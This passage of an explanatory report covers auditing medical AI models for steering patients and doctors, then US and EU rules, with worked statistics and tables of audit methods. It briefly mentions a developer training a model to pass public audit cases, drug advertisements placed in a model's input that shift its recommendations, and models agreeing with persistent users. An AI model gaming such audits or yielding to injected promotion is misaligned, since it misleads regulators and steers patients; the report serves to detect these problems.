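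3. Decide in advance what counts as choosing the drug and how large a shift would matter.
4. Submit each version ten times, in random order, starting a new conversation each time.
5. For each case, take the share of answers that chose the drug with the advertisement and subtract the share without it. Average the 100 differences.

Suppose the drug's share is 35% without the advertisement and 47% with it. The average difference is 12 percentage points, and suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points across cases. With n cases, the 95% confidence interval is

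12 ± 1.96 × 30/√n = 12 ± 1.96 × 30/√100 ≈ 12 ± 5.9

or about 6 to 18 points. The n is the number of cases, not the number of answers. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give ±4.3 points, which is too narrow because ten answers to one case tend to agree. (5WPR's interval for Pfizer had the same fault.) Extra repetitions also can't show how the advertisement would work in other cases, so after the first few an auditor gains more by writing new ones.

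The neutral paragraph separates the effect of promotional wording from the effect of merely mentioning the drug. If the neutral paragraph raised the drug's share by 9 points, only 3 of the 12 points would come from the promotional wording.

Showing that a model's influence is tolerably small takes more cases than detecting a large influence. If the auditor tolerates shifts of up to 3 points, the whole confidence interval must lie between −3 and +3. With the same standard deviation, that takes about 385 cases even if the measured difference is exactly zero. A small test that finds "no significant difference" has usually included too few cases to rule out a larger shift. Testing many elements at once produces false positives. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons of race and sex in their main panel, and without statistical correction about 69 would have looked significant by chance alone.

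An advertisement should make no difference to a model's recommendations, but a patient's wish often should. In Basu's pilot, statements about risk changed the recommendations most, with an average index of 0.31, and statements about autonomy least, at 0.09. The low figure for autonomy may be harmless, because a patient who wants to make their own decisions hasn't said whether they want more treatment or less. Basu plans a larger version with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and clinicians who judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

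Paired tests miss any bias that is the same in every case. A model that always recommends surgery, for example, will show no difference whatever the auditor changes. To find this kind of bias, the auditor has to compare the model with doctors, patients or other models.

### Working backwards from choices

VALUEPRISM makes one such comparison, inferring priorities from the choices that models and doctors make in the same dilemmas.

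An audit depends as much on its choice of cases as on its calculations. Suppose that in every case, refusing treatment both respects the patient's wishes and avoids harm. If a model always recommends refusal, auditors can't tell whether it is favoring autonomy, harm avoidance or both, however many such cases they test. To separate the two, they also need cases in which the patient wants the riskier option. If no case involves scarce resources, the audit will show little about how the model weighs justice.

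The method also needs many cases. Chandak and colleagues tested whether each model's or physician's choices were compatible with giving all four values equal weight. They could rule this out for ten of the 12 models but only 11 of the 25 physicians, who had each answered 50 cases once. Repeating a question adds little information when a model gives the same answer each time.

Chandak and colleagues also wrote the cases to avoid an obvious third option and to make delay difficult, which makes the choices comparable. With a real patient, however, a good adviser might ask another question or suggest a short trial of treatment. The inferred weights therefore describe only what a model does when it has to choose between two options.

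### Rerunning the same cases after every update

An auditor can detect changes in a model by running the same cases with the same prompts and settings whenever the company releases an update. Since companies don't always announce updates, testing on a regular schedule is safer. The auditor should also save the full answers, in case the company withdraws the version that produced them.

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* provides a suitably sized set of 60 ethical dilemmas, each with a yes-or-no answer to a proposed action. The study compared five main models by running every dilemma three times on each. Comparing one model with its own earlier versions on the same set would take only 180 answers per check.

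The auditor should count the changes in each direction as well as measure the average change. If an update moves ten of 100 cases towards surgery and ten others away from it, the rate of surgery recommendations stays the same, but 20 patients would get different advice.

Auditors can also run a fixed set of cases on more than one product. In an earlier structured test, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of true emergencies. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, and found that it leaned towards caution (*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*). Caution is the better error in an emergency, but with mild symptoms the same tendency would mean recommending more care. These results are a reason not to assume that one health product behaves like another.

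A fixed set of test cases becomes less reliable over time. Once the cases are public, they can end up in the training text of later models, and a developer could also train a model to do well on them. Keeping half of the cases private helps auditors detect this, because a model that improves only on the public half has probably learned those cases. Medicine also changes, so clinicians need to check periodically that both options in each case are still acceptable.

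### Testing the product that people use

Most of these tests are much easier to run through an API, the interface for software developers, because the auditor can submit thousands of cases automatically. But patients use a website or an app, which may give different answers from the API.

The best evidence of this gap comes from shopping advice. In September 2026, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* put 117 real product questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each, through both the websites and the APIs. It compared two answers by dividing the number of websites cited in both by the number cited in either.

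| Comparison | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Website answer with API answer | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Website answers to the same question, repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API answers to the same question, repeated | 37.9% | 43.0% |

The 12.0% is less striking next to the 26.0%, because ChatGPT's website often cites different sources when asked the same question again. Randomness therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because repeated runs of either the website or ChatGPT's API were more alike than the website and the API were. The API also cited more manufacturers and fewer technology publishers than the website did. If the types of source also differed in medicine, an API test could find many citations to drug-company pages when the consumer product cites mostly journals, or the reverse.

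The comparison can't show why the sources differed. The researchers chose API models to match the websites as closely as possible but could not confirm the match for ChatGPT. The comparison also covered only sources, so it doesn't show whether the API would have recommended different products.

Auditors of medical advice should also check its tone, because two AI products could name the same drug equally often and still put very different amounts of pressure on the reader. On the websites, the researchers found that ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person, with phrases such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews.

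Even a test of the real website can miss influences on patients. The researchers used logged-out sessions with no history, whereas a patient may have months of earlier conversations. OpenAI first tested advertisements on logged-in users, so an audit of logged-out sessions might have missed them. A reasonable compromise is to run perhaps 100 cases through both the API and the website, using ordinary accounts for the website. If the shares of each option agree closely, the auditor can run the remaining thousands through the API. Otherwise, the API results can't be assumed to apply to the website.

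### Tracing advice to its sources

When an answer cites sources, an auditor can check that each one exists, supports the claim, and is the current edition for the patient's country. If the source is a guideline, the auditor should also check that the answer gives the recommendation the same strength as the guideline does.

Citations that pass all these checks can still be one-sided. ChatGPT's API reports both the pages its search returned and the pages it cited. For shopping questions, it returned an average of 37.4 pages per question and cited 3.2. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the uncited pages affected the answer, but an auditor can compare the cited pages with the full set. If half of the pages returned for a medical question favoured waiting and every cited page favoured surgery, the selection would be biased towards surgery.

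Removing a document gives stronger evidence that it affects the answer. The auditor saves the documents that the software retrieved, deletes one, asks the question again many times and compares the answers. The Google researchers did something similar when they replaced a current guideline with a superseded one. Deleting only one document at a time can be misleading, though. Suppose a model recommends surgery in 80% of answers when it has ten documents, two of which support surgery. Removing either one might leave the figure at 80%, because the other contains the same argument, while removing both might lower it to 50%. Ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations, so in practice the auditor would delete random groups and estimate each document's contribution statistically. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial product, because they don't control what it retrieves.

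Tracing a lean to the training text is harder still. The ideal experiment would remove a passage, train the model again and see whether its answers changed. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

change in the answer's log-probability ≈ gᵀH⁻¹h

Here g measures how the log-probability of the answer changes with a tiny change in each of the model's internal numbers, and h does the same for the model's error on the training passage. H describes how the total training error curves around the finished model. It has a row and a column for every internal number, so a model with 52 billion of them would need about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. No computer can store that many, so researchers have to approximate H.

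In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic estimated which training passages influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had to limit their search to a filtered part of the training text, and found that influence was usually spread over many passages. This makes steering harder to audit, because a tendency to recommend surgery probably comes from many ordinary passages, none of which looks suspicious. It may also come partly from post-training, which their analysis of pre-training text did not cover.

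Outsiders also need the training text, which most companies keep private. For a few models with published training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, software can find passages that match an answer word for word. A match shows where the model could have learned a phrase, but not that the passage caused the recommendation. On the largest commercial models, tracing can suggest passages worth investigating but can't yet explain why a model tends to recommend one good treatment over another. Training small models with and without the suspect text, as Alber and colleagues did with misinformation, is still the more convincing test.

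### Following the advice into prescriptions

Researchers can randomise access to find out whether a model's lean reaches patients. A hospital gives the tool to a random half of its clinicians or patients and compares prescriptions and test orders between the halves, counting everyone in each half whether or not they used the tool. The Sichuan trial did this with patients. The main weakness is that people without access may consult another model on their own, which makes the halves more alike.

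A hospital system that plans to give every clinic the tool can still randomise the order in which they get it. Suppose 12 clinics start in randomly chosen groups of three, one group per quarter. In the first quarter, the share of patients who get a scan rises from 30% to 36% in the three clinics that have started, and from 30% to 32% in the nine that are waiting. The 2-point rise in the waiting clinics is an estimate of what would have happened without the tool, so the tool's estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. With so few clinics, one unusual clinic could distort the result. If the tool were updated halfway through, early and late clinics would have tried different versions. Once the last group starts, no clinics are left for comparison.

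Where every clinician already uses AI, researchers can randomly assign clinicians to different models. Suppose that in laboratory tests on cases like the hospital's, model A recommends surgery 70% of the time and model B 40%. If 52% of patients have surgery when their clinicians use A and 46% when they use B, the 30-point difference in advice has produced a 6-point difference in treatment, or a fifth as much. This would come close to the missing trial of slanted advice, with real decisions. The comparison needs no group without AI, but if both models favour surgery equally, it won't detect their influence, however strong. The hospital would also need to limit the trial to models it was willing to use anyway, and tell the people involved.

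These designs depend on records of what the tool advised. According to Mount Sinai, Kohane has warned that many doctors already use tools such as OpenEvidence "without visibility or oversight by health care systems". *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a common standard for logging each time an AI model interacts with a person or another program. Each entry has nine fields, including the model, the user, the inputs, the outputs and the outcome.

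The researchers tried MedLog in four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. In intensive care, the entries showed more laboratory tests after an AI alert that a patient was getting worse. The entries alone can't show that the alert caused the tests, since patients who trigger alerts are presumably sicker, but they could if combined with random assignment. None of the deployments involved a chatbot giving treatment advice, and MedLog would not record a doctor's use of an outside website unless that website also adopted the standard.

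### Labels for a model's values

Audit results help a doctor or hospital only if the results arrive in a usable form. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper in the journal NEJM AI, proposed a value label called "Values In the Model" (VIM), a public statement of the values that a clinical AI system's recommendations express. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that Kohane led the paper as part of the Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE) project.

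The paper gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each service recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation, and neither shows whose interests shaped it.

The developer would supply part of a VIM label by stating whether the system takes a particular viewpoint, such as that of a hospital paid for each service, and whether its training or instructions favour more care or less. The rest would come from testing the system on a large library of cases in which values conflict. These tests would show whether it tends towards aggressive or conservative treatment, how it weighs autonomy against preventing harm, and how much it tries to save resources. Basu explains that the label would separate allocative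 values, which concern resources and business models, from the values involved in caring for one patient.

It is unclear who would maintain the labels. Basu reports that the RAISE group found no existing organisation with the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. The organisation would also need to be independent. The HMS Center for Bioethics (2025) describes a RAISE conference in September 2025 that worked on a framework for testing AI systems' values, with support from companies including Microsoft, AWS and Palantir. Such support doesn't discredit the proposal, but an organisation that depended on technology companies for money would find it awkward to publish an unflattering label.

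One objection to labelling a model's values is that they may differ across medicine. Basu concludes that each specialty would need its own label, because GPT-5.2's defaults differed between the heart patient and the cancer patient. That conclusion rests on two patients, but a single label for all of medicine would not show any such difference. Separate labels for 30 specialties, renewed after every update, would be a lot of work. They would also have to describe the finished product, since a hospital's standing instructions could change the underlying model's values.

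Experts also disagree about which values a choice expresses. When physicians retagged the VALUEPRISM cases, their agreement was 0.527 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers often want at least 0.667 before drawing tentative conclusions. A label giving a model's "autonomy score" would therefore look more exact than it was.

The RAISE proposal would partly address this problem by also comparing a system's choices with those of different groups. A label might show that a system's choices matched those of most insurers in 80% of cases and those of most patients in 55%. Calculating these figures doesn't require tagging values, but someone still has to choose the cases and recruit the groups.

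Finally, a doctor with only a minute for an AI answer is unlikely to read a separate label about the system's values, and one who did would still have to work out what "leans towards intervention" means for the patient. I think labels would be more useful to hospital software buyers, who have time to compare products and whose choice affects thousands of patients. But they would still depend on honest disclosure, and a company in Practice Fusion's position would be unlikely to list an opioid manufacturer's payment on its label. The independent tests therefore matter more than the developer's statement.

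### Collecting doctors' decisions around the world

Comparing models with people requires a record of what people decide. The Human Values Project, an international effort led from Harvard Medical School, aims to provide one. A major part of Kohane's original plan was a Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, which would collect both the decisions people make and those they think they should make. Planned settings include rural India and Chinese and American cities, according to Harvard Magazine. The project also aims to measure models' default decisions and how well models can adapt to a community's decisions.

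By October 2026, the project had results from doctors in several regions, which Kohane discussed in an interview with Boles (2026), *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans*. In one case, the decision was whether to place a feeding tube against the will of a woman with severe anorexia who refuses to eat. Doctors split about evenly, and so did the models. Across the project's cases, American doctors gave more weight to autonomy than doctors in East Asia, South America and Central Europe. Kohane suggests that American doctors' education or fear of malpractice suits may explain this. On average, the models agreed more often with doctors elsewhere than with American doctors.

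In the VALUEPRISM results, all 12 models gave autonomy less weight than a panel of US physicians did, but if American doctors are unusual in this respect, some of the gap reflects the choice of panel. That possibility also complicates the idea that models are American by default. They tend to apply American clinical criteria, according to the Google study, but their priorities seem closer to those of doctors abroad.

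These international comparisons depend heavily on who takes part. Doctors at a university hospital in one country may differ from doctors at a village clinic in another because of their workplaces as much as their cultures. The findings Kohane described are also about doctors, and patients could decide quite differently.

Kohane has said developers can and should tune models to reflect local differences. That would make a model's defaults more familiar to local doctors, but it would not protect a patient who disagrees with the local majority. In the anorexia case, a model tuned to a country where 60% of doctors would place the tube might recommend it every time, even though 40% of doctors there would not. The project's data would be more useful for showing doctors that their colleagues are divided than for tuning models.

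### Which method for which influence?

| Route of influence | Method that could reveal it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text used in pre-training | Train small models with and without the text; use influence estimates to find candidates | Small models may behave differently, and companies rarely share the text |
| Cautious rules in post-training | Train two copies of a model that differ only in the rule | Only the developer can do it |
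| Assumptions about a patient's group | Paired test that changes only the group | Can show the gap but not its origin |
| Guidelines and other retrieved documents | Swap the edition or remove groups of documents; compare the wording with the panel's grades | Outsiders seldom control retrieval |
| Default value orientation | Infer values from many choices and compare them with those of doctors and patients | Depends on disputed tags and on who is in the comparison group |
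| Failure to respond to a patient's wishes | Paired test that changes only the stated wish | Clinicians must judge how much the advice should have changed |
| Agreement with a persistent user | Paired conversations over several turns | Simulated users may be more stubborn than real ones |
| Advertising | Paired test with an advertisement and a neutral paragraph, then a check of the real product | The auditor may not know what text the product gives the model |
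| Hidden standing instructions | Run the same cases through the finished product and the underlying model | Other differences between the two can look like an instruction |
| An unannounced update | Rerun a fixed set of cases on a schedule | Published cases can leak into training |
| Any of these reaching actual care | Randomise access, the order of roll-out or the choice of model, and follow prescriptions | Needs many patients, a willing hospital and linked records |

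## What do current rules require, and what do they leave out?

No major rule in the United States or the European Union requires anyone to measure whether a medical AI model favours one acceptable option over another. Existing rules cover other things, such as payments, false claims and software that nobody can check. The table lists the main ones as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What brings it into play | Status |
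|---|---|---|
| US device law, as applied to decision support | Software whose advice a clinician can't independently check, or that advises patients | Guidance final since January 2026 |
| US disclosure rules for certified record software | A predictive tool supplied with the software | End on 28 December 2026 |
| US Anti-Kickback Statute | A payment meant to induce a recommendation | In force |
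| US drug-advertising rules | Promotion by or for a drug's maker | In force |
| California's AB 489 | An AI system that implies it is a licensed professional | In force since January 2026 |
| EU medical-device law | Software that its maker intends for a medical purpose | In force |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | A high-risk system, which includes most AI medical devices | August 2027 at the earliest for devices |
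| EU ban on advertising prescription drugs to the public | Promotion aimed at the public | In force |

### When is decision support a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and some software counts as a device. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts clinical decision support that meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets them:

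1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as patients' records, published studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it.

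The fourth condition matters most for language models. The FDA recommends meeting it with a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation studies. The software should also show what is unknown about the patient and identify its sources, including the date or version of any guideline.

These requirements are sensible and would help a doctor catch an outdated guideline, but they would do little about a model that leans toward one of several reasonable options. If a model recommends surgery and cites three good trials, a doctor who reviews the basis will find it sound, and would have found the basis for waiting just as sound. The condition also concerns what the software enables doctors to do, not what they do with it. In Qazi's first trial, even AI-trained physicians with plenty of time did worse when the advice contained errors they could have found.

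The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a medical device partly because of automation bias, since people in a hurry rely more heavily on automated advice. But many preference-sensitive decisions, such as whether to have an operation for back pain, allow weeks of thought, so they tend to be ones where the FDA expects clinicians' own judgement to be enough.

The third condition comes closer to a rule against steering. The FDA holds that software offering a list of options can qualify for the exemption, but software giving one specific output does not. In the earlier worked example, a tool that printed only "option A" would be a device, since B is also acceptable. A tool that listed A first and B second for every patient could be exempt, because the FDA accepts prioritised lists. A list probably doesn't protect anyone. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists gave GPT-4's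 wrong diagnosis far more often when it topped a ranked list than when it appeared alone.

The January 2026 revision loosened this condition. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency changed its enforcement plans but not its reading of the law, and that it does not explain how a developer should decide that a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". The FDA also issued the revision without requesting public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

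On its face, the exception doesn't cover preference-sensitive decisions, because they have more than one appropriate option. The FDA's examples make this less clear. One is software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. For some patients only one of those makes sense, but for many the choice depends on how they feel about surgery. Another example is a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes the patient's preferences into account. The agency evidently knows that preferences matter, but it doesn't make asking about them a condition of the exception.

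Even if a tool were classified as a device, FDA review might not prevent it from steering patients or physicians. The FDA reviews devices for safety and effectiveness, and a tool that always picked the same one of two safe, effective treatments could meet both standards.

Software that makes recommendations to patients is not exempt and meets the definition of a device, though the FDA chooses not to regulate many low-risk products. Device status also depends on the maker's intended use, so a company has a reason to describe its chatbot as a source of information rather than of diagnosis or treatment. Chen and colleagues point out that general-purpose models are not reviewed before release, so the caution in their responses is a form of self-regulation by developers.

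### Disclosure rules about to end

A different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that holds patients' records. Since January 2025, its HTI-1 rule has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to show users 31 "source attributes", a list often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes cover who built and paid for the tool, its training data, its known risks, and how well it performs.

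On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a new rule, HTI-5, that removes the model cards from 28 December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends the duty to manage the tools' risks, including monitoring for a decline in performance. ONC had first proposed cutting 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but cut only 14. It still removed the model cards, although a large majority of the public comments opposed this, according to Nonalgorithmic.

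None of the attributes measured which treatments a tool favours, and the rule never covered a doctor's use of a separate AI website. The most useful attribute for detecting steering was probably the funding source. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) shows that the earlier criteria for decision support already included it. A hospital that learned that an opioid manufacturer had paid for an alert would have known to examine it more closely. From late December, a hospital that wants such facts about a predictive tool will have to demand them in its contract.

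ONC argues that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. That rule requires hospitals and other providers to look for discrimination in the decision tools they use. This could reveal a model that treats patients differently by race or sex, but not one that steers every patient in the same direction. The rule also doesn't list income or housing as protected traits, though those labels produced some of the clearest gaps in the Mount Sinai tests.

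California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, regulates how an AI system presents itself. According to Chen and colleagues, it bans terms, phrases or design elements that imply care from a licensed professional, and state licensing boards can enforce the ban. Patients may give less weight to a chatbot that doesn't pose as a doctor. But the law does not cover the content of the advice, so a chatbot can comply and still give advice as slanted as any other chatbot's.

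Another California law, AB 3030, requires clinics to add a disclaimer when they use generative AI to write to patients about their care. Clinics can omit the disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption relies on the reviewer to catch problems, which is reasonable for a wrong dose but much less so for wording that steers the patient toward one option.

### Paying for a recommendation

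The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay someone to recommend a drug, test or service that a federal health programme covers. Because the statute uses the word "recommend", it covers software without a broad reading, as the Practice Fusion case showed. A company that paid an AI developer to favour its drug in answers to doctors would run a serious legal risk.

However, the statute applies only when there is payment and intent, and most of the routes described so far involve neither. If a model favors a famous brand because it is mentioned so often online, no one has paid for that preference. Paying for an ordinary advertisement beside an answer is also different from paying for the answer, and advertising to doctors is generally legal.

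Even when there is a payment, the government may have to show that it changed what was prescribed. To recover money, prosecutors often rely on the False Claims Act, which treats a bill to a federal programme as false if it results from a kickback. By early 2025, three federal appeals courts had read this to mean that the prescription would not have happened without the kickback, while a fourth required only a link between them. Meeting the stricter standard means comparing prescribing with and without the kickback, and everyday records lack that comparison. Prosecutors can use other legal theories, and a written agreement to sway doctors would still be powerful evidence in a criminal case.

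Drug-advertising law has a similar gap. American rules require a drug's maker, and anyone acting for it, to present risks fairly alongside benefits, but they govern only the advertisement, not what a model does after processing it. In the experiment by Omar's team, the advertisements were labelled as paid clearly enough to satisfy a labelling rule, but the recommendations still shifted. The FDA's guidance explicitly does not cover the labelling of decision-support software that drug companies distribute. Crossman and colleagues list the resulting open questions, including how to label sponsored material in health conversations and how an AI system should declare a conflict of interest.

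The European Union bans advertising prescription drugs to the public. Of all these rules, the ban comes closest to preventing a lean in a model's answers, because it removes a cause instead of relying on someone to notice the effect. It also covers more than paid advertisements. In *Damgaard* (2009), the EU's highest court held that information about a medicine can count as advertising even when a third party spreads it independently of the manufacturer. No court appears to have applied that reasoning to a chatbot's answer, and doing so would be awkward because a model has no purpose of its own to promote a sale. Companies may still advertise to doctors, within limits.

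### Europe's duty to guard against automation bias

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can stay aware of this bias and disregard or override the output.

Whether a medical tool is high-risk under the EU's AI Act depends mostly on device law. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in a class that an outside body must assess, and AI in that class is high-risk. As in America, a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside device law if its maker does not intend it for medical use.

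The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year, and in December it proposed that most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. On either timetable, the oversight duty does not yet bind any medical device.

When it does apply, it will probably help more with errors than with a model's tendency to favor some reasonable options over others. Even a doctor who is fully aware of automation bias has no reason to override a particular recommendation if it is reasonable.

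Two less prominent parts of the Act may be more useful. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the organisations using them must keep those logs for at least six months. If the logs included the systems' recommendations, comparing a few thousand of them could reveal whether a system favours certain treatments. Since February 2025, the Act has also prohibited manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people into decisions they would not otherwise have made. This closely describes deliberate steering, but the prohibition applies only where significant harm is likely, and a patient steered from one good drug to another would struggle to show such harm.

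### Who is liable?

If a patient sues, courts generally ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, even when software advised the doctor. A doctor can be liable for harm caused by following bad advice or rejecting good advice. The hospital may also be liable, as the doctor's employer or for its choice of tool. Suing the developer is harder in the United States, because courts have not settled when software counts as a product and the developer can argue that the doctor made the decision.

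Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this arrangement favours following AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give non-standard care did not similarly protect doctors.

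Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described to participants a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with about 50% if the system had missed it too, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions.

These were short written stories, and real trials have expert witnesses and judges. When two treatments are both acceptable, a doctor who chose either should in principle win a lawsuit. But if the software recommends surgery and the doctor recommends waiting, a lawyer can use the written record of that disagreement if the patient gets worse. A doctor who agrees with the software has a record in their favour. If the software tends to recommend surgery, the fear of a lawsuit therefore probably pushes doctors toward surgery too.

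Informed consent law gives patients a little protection from a model's influence, because doctors generally have to tell them about reasonable alternatives they might otherwise never have heard of. It protects them less when the model's wording favors one of the options they are told about.

New EU product-liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This should help patients injured by faulty software. But claimants must still show damage, and the rules recognise none when a patient recovers well from an operation they would not otherwise have chosen.

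### The argument over new duties

The case for more disclosure rests partly on reports from hospitals. The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed HTI-5 after asking hospitals in the state about the decision tools they buy. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and they generally knew little about how it worked. The department also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The stronger evidence is that 36 health systems went on to use the coalition's model cards, since respondents can rate transparency as important without acting on it.

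ONC replies that hardly anybody reads the model cards. It found no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute, and argued that the cost of compliance discouraged new products. It also objected that other technology companies working in health care faced no such duty. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the changes in HTI-5 but was still evaluating the rule. ONC estimates savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, of which the model cards are only one part.

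ONC is probably right about doctors at the bedside. Nonalgorithmic responds that the cards' actual readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor software. The California Department of Justice argues that if clinicians find the cards hard to use, the government should improve them. The objection about unequal treatment is stronger when it comes to steering, because the duty applied to medical record software but not to the websites where doctors and patients ask most of their questions. That gap could equally justify extending the duty.

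Access to records can reveal more than a label. Medicare is testing AI-assisted approval of certain treatments in six states, with vendors whose pay depends partly on the savings from denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. So clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. The gap doesn't prove that the software leaned toward refusal, because it may have passed uncertain cases to humans. But people outside the programme could raise that question only because they had a record of both the software's answer and the final decision.

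Privacy is the most serious objection to opening conversation logs. People tell chatbots about abortions, addictions and suicidal thoughts, and removing names does not always hide who wrote a detailed message. Developers can also fairly object that each new requirement takes time to meet, and that delaying a useful model can harm patients too. The model in the Kenyan clinics, for example, may have done more good than harm.

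Both objections are weak against some possible duties. An auditor can test the finished product with invented cases, without seeing any patient's conversation. The auditor needs only permission to run several thousand questions and notice of when the model changes. A company could grant both after release, so the audit would not delay the product. Showing whether a model's lean affects what patients are prescribed would require logs linked to prescriptions. Those logs contain private data, so the privacy objection is much harder to answer.

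Better rules would also have to be enforceable. Crossman and colleagues want regulators to penalise people who manipulate medical answers, but concede that accountability may be impossible where nobody can prove the manipulation. A ban on undisclosed payments can be enforced with evidence from whistleblowers and bank records. To stop models from unduly favouring particular treatments or other options, regulators would need an agreed measure of how far a model may lean, and for most medical decisions nobody has yet established how often well-informed patients would choose each option.
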